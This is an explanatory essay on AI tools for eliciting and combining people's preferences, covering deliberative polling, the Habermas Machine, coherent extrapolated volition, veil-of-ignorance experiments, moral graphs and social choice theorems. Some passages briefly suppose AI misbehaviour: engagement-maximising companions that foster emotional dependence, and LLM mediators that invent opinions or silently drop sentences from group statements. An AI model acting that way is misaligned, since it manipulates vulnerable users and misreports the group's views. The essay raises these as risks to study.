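# Using AI to find out what people want and to design institutions around it

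## What problem are these tools meant to solve?

Researchers, companies and governments are trying to use AI to help large groups say what they want, settle disagreements and write rules they can all accept. Most of this work relies on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can read, summarise and write it. Some uses are modest. For example, a transport ministry may want to know which ride-hailing rules both taxi drivers and passengers would accept. The most ambitious use would be to work out what humanity as a whole wants and to steer AI itself accordingly.

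Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, made an early case for the ambitious version. He told AI safety researchers in 2017 that "we need a way to figure out what humanity wants". He was speaking at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Whenever he spoke in public about value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people value, someone asked whose values he meant. He usually mumbled that most human values are too obvious to mention, since everyone likes the planet at roughly room temperature. He admitted in the talk that this answer leaves a massive problem unsolved.

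He said that nobody has a complete list of human values. Asking people won't produce one, because what they say they value differs from what they actually value, and their values keep changing. Institutions also have a poor record of acting on values that everybody already knows about. The League of Nations failed to prevent the Second World War, but not for lack of information, since it was well known in 1938 that most Europeans dreaded another war. The United Nations has a reputation for ineffectiveness, despite its success against smallpox and ozone loss.

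Tallinn proposed designing "explicit mechanisms" to combine the views of people all over the world on what kind of future to aim for. Anyone should be able to inspect these mechanisms, and they should be hard to game or corrupt. He thought they would probably need something like a veil of ignorance, an idea from political philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing which position in society they will occupy. In his version, a participant could gain from the system only as a random member of humanity. The result would give philanthropists and politicians a common point of reference, and it would let AI developers show that they were working towards a future other people had asked for. Eventually, it should be able to guide a superhuman AI safely.

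The talk was a sketch, and it left a problem unresolved. If people's statements are a poor guide to their values, then even a mechanism that adds up their opinions accurately starts from poor inputs. Much of the later work tries to improve those inputs by giving people information and time to argue before counting their answers.

### From aligning AI to aligning everything

Six years later, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) extended the problem to institutions. It argues that today's most powerful systems are governments, firms and international bodies, and that nothing guarantees these act on what people want either. It therefore treats aligning institutions and aligning AI as cases of the same problem. Any system that tries to bring the future into line with human will has to find out what people want, identify the actions it could take, predict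 what each would do, assess how well those results fit what people want, and carry out the best one. A democratic government, for example, learns what people want through elections and polls, commissions studies to predict the effects of its options, and has its ministries carry out its decisions. A company learns what people want from its sales, and chatbot developers often learn it by having people rate the chatbot's answers.

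In simplified form, leaving out the sum over all future times, their rule for the best action is:

a* = argmax over a of Σₓ P(x | a) · φ(x, w)

Here *a* is an action, *x* is a possible future, and P(x | a) is the probability of *x* if the system takes action *a*. The letter *w* stands for the record of what people want, and φ measures how well a future fits that record. The system picks the action with the best expected fit.

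Everything then depends on *w*, which Konya and colleagues picture as a table with a row for every human being and a column for every "item", meaning a sentence, a video or anything else that describes some feature of a possible future. Each cell records how well the item fits that person's will. Following Thomas Hobbes, they take a person's will to be the preference that remains after deliberation and moves the person to act.

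The table is far too large for people to fill in. If every person on Earth contributed one item and then spent every second of a year judging items at ten seconds each, they would fill 0.04 per cent of it, by the paper's calculation. Finishing would take more than thirty lifetimes. Software would have to predict nearly all the cells from a few. The paper also leaves open which rule should merge billions of conflicting rows into one verdict, and acknowledges that readers may find this unsatisfactory. This is a large gap, because two reasonable rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same table.

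Still, they end by proposing to create a trusted public record of human will that anyone may use for free, build deliberation into powerful institutions, and make sure that the most powerful AI systems follow the record. They suggest spending $10 billion to $100 billion a year on this. That figure is based on a rule of thumb about how much firms spend on market research, so it is hard to take as a serious estimate. Konya also works at Remesh, whose consultation software is one of the tools the paper proposes using.

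The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, splits the work differently in its founding whitepaper. One half is "value elicitation", which means finding better ways to draw out and combine what groups believe and want. The other half is rebuilding the institutions that develop technology, because knowing what people value achieves little if nobody with power has a reason to act on it. One of the organisation's suggestions for bringing collective values into an organisation's decisions is to replace one board member with a collective decision process. Its first planned pilot for rebuilding institutions is a company that caps its investors' returns. It concedes that many promising schemes lack data on how well they work in different settings.

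### Polls, votes, deliberation and mechanisms

These proposals lean on a few ordinary words that are easy to run together.

In a poll, a researcher asks a sample of people fixed questions and counts the answers, but the count doesn't automatically lead to a decision. A vote has a rule, known to voters beforehand, that turns ballots into a decision. This difference is crucial to Konya and colleagues, who hold that an act reveals a person's will only if it is voluntary and considered and the person understands what it will help to bring about. Voting in an election can meet that standard, but answering a telephone survey about tax policy mostly can't.

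Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others and may change their minds before a decision. The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades arguing that both polls and elections need more of it. *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019) cites a large body of research showing that the public in almost every country knows little about policy and pays it little attention. People also tend to hear the side they already like. Even an accurate count of such opinions may record little more than the influence of the latest advertising campaign. Fishkin wants to measure considered preferences, meaning what people favour after information and reflection.

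A whole country can't easily meet in one room, so the usual answer is sortition, which means choosing people by lottery. The idea comes from Athens, where the Assembly's meeting place could hold about 6,000 of the 30,000 to 60,000 citizens entitled to attend (women, slaves and resident foreigners were not). After the disasters of the Peloponnesian War, Athens limited the Assembly's power with smaller bodies chosen by lot. One of these, the Council of 500, decided which proposals the Assembly could consider. A proposal that the Assembly passed became law only if another randomly chosen panel heard the arguments for a day and approved it by majority.

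Fishkin's case for reviving the method rests on the fact that the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, whether it represents a city or a continent. This holds only if the sample is random, and the Athenians drew theirs from men who had volunteered. Modern organisers face a similar difficulty, because people can decline the invitation.

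Fishkin's own design, the Deliberative Poll, starts by surveying a random sample of people. They spend a weekend reading balanced material, talking in small moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree, then answer the same survey again. The change in their answers estimates how public opinion would move if the public knew more. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* explains that he meant the poll to inform parliaments, not replace them.

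A citizens' assembly goes further by having around 100 people chosen by lottery study a question over several weeks or months and write recommendations. Ireland's assembly discussed the country's constitutional ban on most abortions over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent of its members backed abortion without restriction up to twelve weeks of pregnancy. In the referendum of May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban. Konya and colleagues interpret the similar results as a sign that the assembly was a fair proxy for an informed public. The similarity is some evidence for this, but weaker than it looks, because the voters answered a different question and campaigners had used the assembly's report to persuade them.

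A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do and what outcome follows. Voting systems and auctions are mechanisms, and so is the rule for sharing a cake in which one child cuts and the other chooses. The rule works even if both children are selfish, because a child who cuts unevenly gets the smaller piece. People who organise deliberations hope that participants will argue in good faith, while mechanism designers assume that they may not and look for rules under which selfish behaviour still gives an acceptable result. Tallinn's example was a "decentralised court", which enlists random people as jurors through a blockchain (a shared record that no single authority controls) and rewards them for verdicts that society at large would find fair.

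### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin is best known in this debate for warning that mass participation, political equality and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with familiar democratic processes that each lack one of the three.

| Process | What it achieves | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
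| National election | Nearly everyone may take part, and each vote counts the same | Deliberation: voters need not weigh the issues before they choose |
| Open online forum | Many people take part and argue at length | Equality: organised groups and people with spare time dominate |
| Deliberative Poll | Everyone has an equal chance of selection, and those selected deliberate | Mass participation: almost the whole population stays at home |

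The trilemma is a generalisation from experience, not a theorem. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have sketched a "Deliberation Day" that would engage an entire population. The obstacles are mainly time, money and attention. If each of N participants offers one statement, there are N² possible pairings of a reader with a statement, but the total time available for reading grows only in proportion to N. If each person can consider fifty statements, everyone in a group of ten can read everyone else's. In a group of 1,000, each person can read only 5 per cent of the statements, and in a group of 10,000, half of one per cent. Konya and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between richness and scale: a jury of about ten can talk freely, an assembly of about 100 needs more structure, and online systems that reach 10,000 lose most of the human contact.

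Before LLMs arrived, platforms such as Polis and Remesh already let thousands of people submit short statements and vote on one another's, with software mapping who agrees with whom. Tessler and colleagues point out that these systems work mainly from the votes and make little use of the reasons people give. An LLM can read hundreds of paragraphs of these reasons and draft a text that tries to reflect them fairly, which no human mediator could do for 1,000 people in a reasonable time. The amount of text that leading models can handle at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Konya and colleagues add that an LLM could hold a separate conversation with every participant, explaining the issue at the right level and asking why they hold a view. This would make up for the shortage of skilled moderators.

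That is why the trilemma seemed easier to escape, and early results were encouraging. Participants preferred statements drafted by the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator from Google DeepMind, to those of human mediators. But their groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the system, warn that a model rewarded for winning a large crowd's endorsement may produce short, bland text. They also ask how anyone would check a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions, some of which the model might have invented. One answer they propose is to seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then merge the results ten at a time, so that people can inspect every layer. This still needs testing in real settings.

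A harder problem is that an LLM saves the organiser reading time but gives citizens no extra time. Someone who reads a fair summary of 1,000 opinions learns something but doesn't meet any of the people who hold them. Whether this counts as deliberation depends on what deliberation is for. A good summary may be enough if the aim is an informed judgement, but probably not if the aim is also for opponents to come to trust one another.

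### Finding out, agreeing and keeping

The hopes described so far combine three jobs: finding out what people want, agreeing on common rules, and keeping to them. In the Irish case, different people did each job. The assembly found out what a group of informed citizens favoured. Parliament had to listen and reply to the recommendations but did not have to accept them, and it took a referendum to turn them into a rule. Legislators, hospitals and courts then had to keep to that rule, long after the assembly had ended.

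Success means something different in each job. Finding out what people want is a measurement problem, and it succeeds if the result matches what they would say on reflection. For an agreement, it matters whether the people who lose out still have reason to accept it, which even a perfectly accurate survey cannot settle. Whether the parties keep to a rule depends on what each stands to gain by breaking it and on who would notice. The League of Nations, for example, had a written agreement that its members failed to keep.

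LLMs help most directly with finding out what people want, because so much of that work is reading and summarising. They may also help people reach agreement by drafting terms that nobody had thought of. Tallinn placed more hope in satellites, sensors and blockchains for keeping agreements, since these make conduct visible or records hard to alter. He warned in the same talk that better coordination tools would also make it easier to collude.

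## Is there such a thing as what humanity wants?

Konya and colleagues treat finding out what people want as a measurement problem, which assumes that there is something to measure. Their table has a cell for every person's view of every item, and the difficulty lies in filling it in. Other researchers doubt this assumption, or think the cells should hold something else. What humanity wants could be the sum of everyone's present preferences, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, or what they would choose without knowing their own place in society. Or it may not exist until people create it by deliberating. A developer who hopes to follow humanity's wishes has to pick one of these definitions, and each requires very different work. A survey firm could add up present preferences within weeks, but nobody knows how to compute what people would want after ideal reflection.

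### Adding up present preferences

Pollsters have estimated public opinion from random samples since the 1930s, and AI companies such as Anthropic now run their own interviews and surveys. Defining what humanity wants as the sum of people's answers is attractive because it takes them at their word and nobody has to judge whose preferences are wise. But combining the answers is difficult. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. There is also a problem with the answers themselves, before anyone combines them.

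Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that people often partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them. George Gallup, the pioneer of polling, described public opinion as the pulse of democracy, but a pulse exists whether or not anyone measures it. Few people have a ready opinion on most policies, so they form one when asked, and their answer depends on the wording, the options they think are open to them, and who is watching. For example, a secret ballot protects voters from coercion, while a public vote makes them answerable to their neighbours. The same people may vote differently under each, and it's hard to say which result shows what they really want.

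Surveys can still be useful. Revel and Pénigaud think that a good picture of public opinion still responds to real changes in what people think, and they compare it to a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing a route. But their argument undermines the idea that a total of what people want exists apart from the method used to measure it. Suppose 60 per cent of people support a rule under one wording and 40 per cent under another that is just as fair. Both figures accurately reflect what people said, and a larger sample won't show which is the true one. The sum of present preferences is a usable guide where answers barely change with the wording. It is least reliable on unfamiliar questions, which include many about the future of AI.

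What people do is also an unreliable guide to what they want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Similarly, a person who can't stop scrolling looks the same in the data as one who loves the app. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under addiction, or by adjusting for bias and ignorance. But each correction requires a judgement about what counts as addiction or full information, and that judgement can't be derived from the choices themselves.

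### What people would want on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, distinguished a person's decision from what he called their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to the whole species, as an initial goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI should work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had matured together for longer. Knowing more would correct factual mistakes, and thinking faster would let people find better plans that they would otherwise need more time to find. The third condition deals with desires that people disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve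 out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, then his volition does not include killing Steve. The fourth is included because nobody forms values alone, so the AI has to model how people would influence one another.

The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust them:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's later wishes are.
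- *Muddle* is how far the wishes contradict themselves.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people share it. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes proved too chaotic overall, the system should shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky was already revising some of these rules when he published them. He also meant the procedure only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated volition could replace with something else.

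The main strength of this account is that it allows for moral error. A perfectly accurate survey of a slave-owning society might have found broad support for slavery. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could find the present-day equivalents, practices that would horrify people if they understood them better.

However, reflection may not have a single end point. A person's settled views may depend on which arguments they met first and whom they discussed them with. Yudkowsky imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who studies for years until he can design an AI, and thought that different possible future Freds would probably design different ones. The result may also depend on how extrapolation is defined. Different reasonable definitions might all give the same answer, or each might give a different stable answer that is acceptable by its own standard. In that case the programmers' choice of definition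 would shape humanity's future, although Yudkowsky insisted that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

He suggested that the system could survey the possible starting points to see whether one was clearly best. But people who had reflected along different routes might also disagree about what makes a starting point best. His other safeguard, that the AI should leave the options open and wait where humanity's course is unpredictable, is more convincing. In proposing it, he concedes that on some questions there is not yet a fact about what humanity wants.

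Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, a helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering. A superintelligence might be better at it, but someone who can't follow its reasoning can't tell whether it has found their deeper wishes or made a mistake. Fishkin's Deliberative Poll is a more modest version of the idea that avoids this problem, because real people do the learning and then speak for themselves.

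### Choosing without knowing your place

The philosopher John Rawls's approach was to remove knowledge instead of adding it. Behind his veil of ignorance, which Tallinn borrowed, people choose principles without knowing their position in society. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that they also don't know their own race, gender, abilities or temperament, so they can't tilt the rules in their own favour. Rawls thought they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* gives in full. The first is that everyone would have the same basic liberties. The second is that inequalities would be acceptable only if they came with positions open to all under fair conditions and brought the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, and predicted that people behind the veil would maximise the overall return.

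Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested a small version of this on rules for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three other players, who were really bots. The players' fields ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the players who started out worst off or maximise the total harvest by helping in the dense fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

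Ignorance made people more likely to favour the worst-off. In the two largest studies, it multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6 and 2.2. A small first study had found a factor of 9.3, but with a very wide margin of error. The effect appeared even when participants knew that the other players were bots. It was no longer statistically detectable when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only charts of the outcomes. So even behind a veil, people's choices depend partly on how the options are described, as Revel and Pénigaud would expect.

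The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. There was no similar effect among people who had chosen the biggest harvest and now stood to lose by it, of whom 29 and 33 per cent kept to their choice. These results give some support to Rawls's belief that people would go on endorsing principles they had chosen impartially, but the support is limited because the new round was hypothetical and participants lost nothing real by keeping to a principle.

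Fairness also seems to explain the choices better than caution does. In the first study, by the researchers' measure, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been rationalising their choices.

The participants were British residents choosing between two rules for a bonus of at most £1.50. Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a mixed rule, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total, though they note that earlier experiments found support for such rules. Their veil of ignorance also hid much less than Rawls's. It hid only the participant's field, so people still knew their own religion, income and health.

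A thicker veil also has a drawback. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, reports that Rawls's critics share a suspicion of how far the veil abstracts from real life. It finds merit in their criticisms but still values the veil as a check on bias, which seems right for AI too. Someone who knows nothing about her own faith or tastes can judge whether a rule shares out benefits fairly, but she has little basis for saying which benefits are worth having.

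### Making a common will

On the remaining account, there is no answer in advance to be found. Konya and colleagues describe deliberation as the period when a person's preferences are still changing, and add that discussion can turn up options that benefit everyone and that nobody could see beforehand. If so, a poll taken before the discussion would have missed the group's eventual choice because nobody had thought of it yet.

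Revel and Pénigaud go further and hold that no collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to express it. They contrast this with Enlightenment thinkers such as Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who expected reason to bring citizens close to consensus. Since then, political experience has shown that some conflicts of value and interest don't go away. They also see a danger in believing that an independent collective will exists, because a ruler who claimed to embody it perfectly could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. A superintelligent AI that claimed to have computed humanity's volition would pose the same danger, and fewer people could check its work.

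The view that deliberation creates a group's will fits the evidence that preferences depend on their setting, but it has difficulties. Two equally well-run assemblies may reach opposite conclusions, and on this view neither can be mistaken. The view also makes it hard to explain what has gone wrong when a group talks itself into something cruel. A defender can say that the discussion was badly informed or that some members were afraid to speak, but then the standards for good discussion come from outside the discussion. And since eight billion people have never deliberated together, humanity as a whole would not yet want anything. Smaller groups that have deliberated would, but that doesn't settle whether their conclusions should bind anyone else.

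### Mapping which values are wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes moral graph elicitation, a method that tries to combine reflection with participation. It asks real people to take one short step of reflection at a time and then joins up the steps, rather than predicting anyone's future self.

It begins with an interview in which a participant picks a situation a chatbot might face, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and an LLM asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. Many people start with a slogan. The LLM then asks what they focus on when they make such choices themselves, or asks for a story about their own life or someone they admire.

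The LLM uses the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to. The card should leave out anything merely practical. If you're choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, for example, the card should include your wish for a place where you can talk intimately, but not your need for the restaurant to be open. Participants can edit their cards until they are satisfied. The format distinguishes between values that share a name. "Honesty", for instance, may mean admitting the limits of the evidence to one person and speaking from the heart to another.

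To compare values, the LLM then writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress, and participants say whether the character became wiser. Here, value *a* counts as wiser than value *b* in a given context if a person who learns to choose by *a* no longer needs *b* in that context, because *a* makes clear what really mattered about *b* or balances it against other concerns. If a majority agrees that the character became wiser, the software draws an arrow from *b* to *a*.

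In the resulting graph, the points are values and the arrows are these judgements, each labelled with its context. To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along chains of links. If one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of asking the whole world to vote on the candidates.

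Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation, using three deliberately divisive situations. The typical participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the last. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among participants who had considered or had an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a plain vote count. The researchers see this as a sign that the values of people with relevant experience can rise to the top without anyone appointing experts.

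These results are encouraging for a 15-minute exercise on abortion, but they measure satisfaction more than wisdom. The LLM wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Telling the same stories with the direction of the change reversed would be a useful test.

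The answer also depends heavily on how a value is defined. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it, and ended up with a concern for her chances to consult trusted mentors. A devout person might object that the commandment was the value and that the concern about mentors dilutes it. However, participants whose first replies looked ideological were no less likely than others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about.

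Edelman and colleagues, a larger team that includes all three inventors of the method, also want institutions to use such records of value. They argue that an AI perfectly aligned with its company still does harm if the company's goals are bad. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" at the platform and then quarterly revenue in the market, and each step loses some of the original wish. Their "full-stack alignment" would align AI systems and institutions together, using "thick" models of value, which record the reasons behind people's choices and how their values fit together. For example, an AI intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay an app's maker according to how much the consumers' lives improved by their own standards. Moral graphs could also guide AI representatives that negotiate with companies at machine speed. Edelman and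 colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", and the intermediary would need a measure of flourishing that companies couldn't game.

### The lonely user

One failure they hope to prevent is an assistant that is built to be as engaging as possible and makes vulnerable people emotionally dependent on it. Suppose a lonely man spends several hours a day talking to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. May the chatbot discourage him from relying on it?

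If present preferences are what count, somebody has to ask people about them, and the wording of the question could decide the result. "Should a companion encourage lonely users to see friends?" would probably get more support than "Should a companion push lonely users away?" The result also depends on whether the survey covers users or the whole public. If the company goes by behaviour instead, a lonely user's long hours with the companion look like satisfaction, which suggests that the companion should carry on.

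Under extrapolated volition, the companion can discourage him somewhat if he would later be grateful for it, as Fred would be for box B. But after a year he might be equally glad whether or not the companion had nudged him, because he might have come to value whichever life he ended up with, evenings with new friends or the companion's company.

Someone choosing behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know whether she will be a housebound user who has no visitors or a teenager who is drifting away from her friends. If she thinks first of the housebound user, she might let the AI companion suggest human company but forbid it to withdraw. If the teenager seems worse off, she might want a firmer rule.

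On the deliberative account, there is no answer until users, their families and others affected have discussed the question. They might come up with an option that no survey had offered, such as letting users decide in advance, while they are feeling well, when the companion should speak up. Another country could discuss the same question and reach a different answer without either country being wrong.

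### A few shared limits

A pluralist would say humanity could agree on a few limits and leave people room to differ within them, so this question doesn't need one answer for everybody. For example, a shared rule might forbid companies from cultivating loneliness for profit but let each user decide how much nudging to accept.

Supporters of quite different accounts lean this way. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced its veil experiments by saying there is no consensus on a single set of human values. Yudkowsky hoped humanity's extrapolated volition would choose a small set of background rules that people could learn, rather than try to optimise every detail of their lives. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate, personalised AI models, or a vote, for conflicts that no wiser value can resolve. Even Tallinn's remark that everyone likes the planet at roughly room temperature works better as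 a limit than as a direction, because it rules out some terrible futures but gives almost no guidance on which of the others to aim for.

People can agree on limits more easily than on a goal, but they still have to decide what the limits are. Edelman and colleagues say their approach imposes no single vision of the good life, but counting some wishes as values and dismissing others as fads or addictions means taking sides in some disputes. Some choices also can't be left to each person or country. The world can't build a superhuman AI for the people who want one and not build it for everyone else. If people still disagree about such a choice after reflection and discussion, they need some rule for combining their views.

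## What can be guaranteed when many people's preferences are combined?

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only voting rule with four attractive properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out: the rule works for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes in votes. The last property means that gaining votes never hurts an option and that one changed vote is enough to break a tie.

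With three or more options, no rule for combining preferences has every property that people might reasonably want. Social choice theory studies these rules mathematically, including which properties they can have together. Its results also apply to AI tools that turn many opinions into one answer, because any such tool uses some rule to combine them.

### How the order of votes can pick the winner

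Suppose a panel of three has to write a rule for AI companions that lonely people use. Option A is to leave users alone, option B is to have the companion occasionally suggest that they see friends, and option C is a firm daily time limit. Ann dislikes interference of any kind. Ben wants the suggestions but would accept a limit. Cara wants the limit, but she thinks suggestions only annoy people, so her second choice is to leave users alone.

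| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A (leave alone) | B (suggest) | C (limit) |
| Ben | B (suggest) | C (limit) | A (leave alone) |
| Cara | C (limit) | A (leave alone) | B (suggest) |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Nicolas de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. A "Condorcet winner" is an option that beats or ties every other option in head-to-head votes, and this panel doesn't have one.

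Suppose majorities on a panel prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the panel first votes on A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C against A, the final winner is B. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the panel's rankings can choose the result by choosing the order of the votes, even though everyone votes honestly and every count is correct.

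Researchers disagree about how often cycles occur. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several studies that found them to be rare in practice, but adds that the field has not fully accepted this. If every possible ranking were equally common, cycles would become more likely as the numbers of voters and options grew.

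### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to be the answer. Arrow asked what any rule for combining rankings should do. His conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, come to this:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent collective ranking, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
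- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, as the panel found. The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended, gives options points for each place in a person's ranking. It avoids cycles but breaks the fourth condition. Suppose a panel of five gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Three members rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by eight points to seven. Then the two B supporters decide they prefer C to A and change their ranking to B, C, A. Every member still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but B now beats A by seven points to six.

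The political scientist William Riker thought Arrow had proved that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen drew a milder conclusion, that rankings alone contain too little information. They show that Ann prefers A to B but not how strongly. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that uses the strength of people's preferences.

But the strength of people's preferences is hard to compare and easy to exaggerate, and Tessler and colleagues give both as reasons to be cautious about adding up strengths in an AI mediator. The Habermas Machine instead predicts how each participant would rank its draft statements and picks a winner with the Schulze method, a ranked-choice voting rule. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method on a platform where AI agents rank statements for their users. Arrow's theorem applies to both systems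 because they work from rankings.

### When it pays to lie

The two B supporters on the panel of five could have turned their defeat into a win by reporting the ranking B, C, A, even if their real ranking was still B, A, C.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that almost every voting rule has this weakness. If a rule accepts all rankings, leaves nothing to chance and picks one winner from at least three options that could each win, then either one person always gets their way or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

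So Tallinn's hope for mechanisms that are hard to game can be met only in part. An AI mediator that takes paragraphs instead of ballots doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because a participant can pretend to detest a compromise she would accept. Still, the theorem doesn't show how often lying helps a voter. To benefit from lying, a voter usually has to know roughly how others will vote, and a lie based on a wrong guess can backfire. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance or accept only certain kinds of rankings.

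### Voting on reasons

Groups often have to agree on reasons as well as on a decision. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all accept that an AI companion should encourage a user to see friends if heavy use is harming him and encouragement would help. If either condition is false, it should keep quiet.

| Member | Is heavy use harming him? | Would encouragement help? | Should the companion encourage him? |
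|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a majority accepts each of the reasons, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. On linked questions like these, no rule can simultaneously accept every consistent set of individual judgements, always give a complete and consistent group judgement, treat all members alike, and settle each question in the same way from people's answers to that question alone.

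The panel can avoid the problem by giving up the last requirement. It could vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, in which case the companion speaks up, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case the companion keeps quiet. Both procedures are reasonable, so whoever chooses between them can decide the outcome.

The same problem arises when an LLM drafts a group statement. If it builds the text from sentences that each have majority support, the reasons may contradict the conclusion. If it drops a sentence to make the text coherent without telling the group, it has made a choice that the group never discussed.

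### When opinions lie along a line

All these results assume that people may hold any combination of views, but real opinions are often more orderly. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

The companion rules have a natural order, from leaving users alone (A) through suggestions (B) to a time limit (C). Ann's and Ben's rankings fit this order, but Cara's doesn't, because she likes both ends better than the middle. If she ranked the options C, B, A, there would be no cycle. B would beat A with the votes of Ben and Cara, and beat C with the votes of Ann and Ben, so the chair could no longer change the result by reordering the votes. The economist Duncan Black showed that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked rankings, the middle voter's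 favourite beats or ties with every other option.

Lying also no longer helps if each person names a favourite point and the middle one wins. Ann is already at one end of the line, so she can't move the result towards herself by exaggerating. If she pretended to want the limit, the middle would move to C, which she likes least.

Deliberation may help to create this kind of order. List and colleagues, including Fishkin, tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fitted a single line. On the original companion panel this share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options. In a million simulated elections with three options, a higher share made a Condorcet winner more likely.

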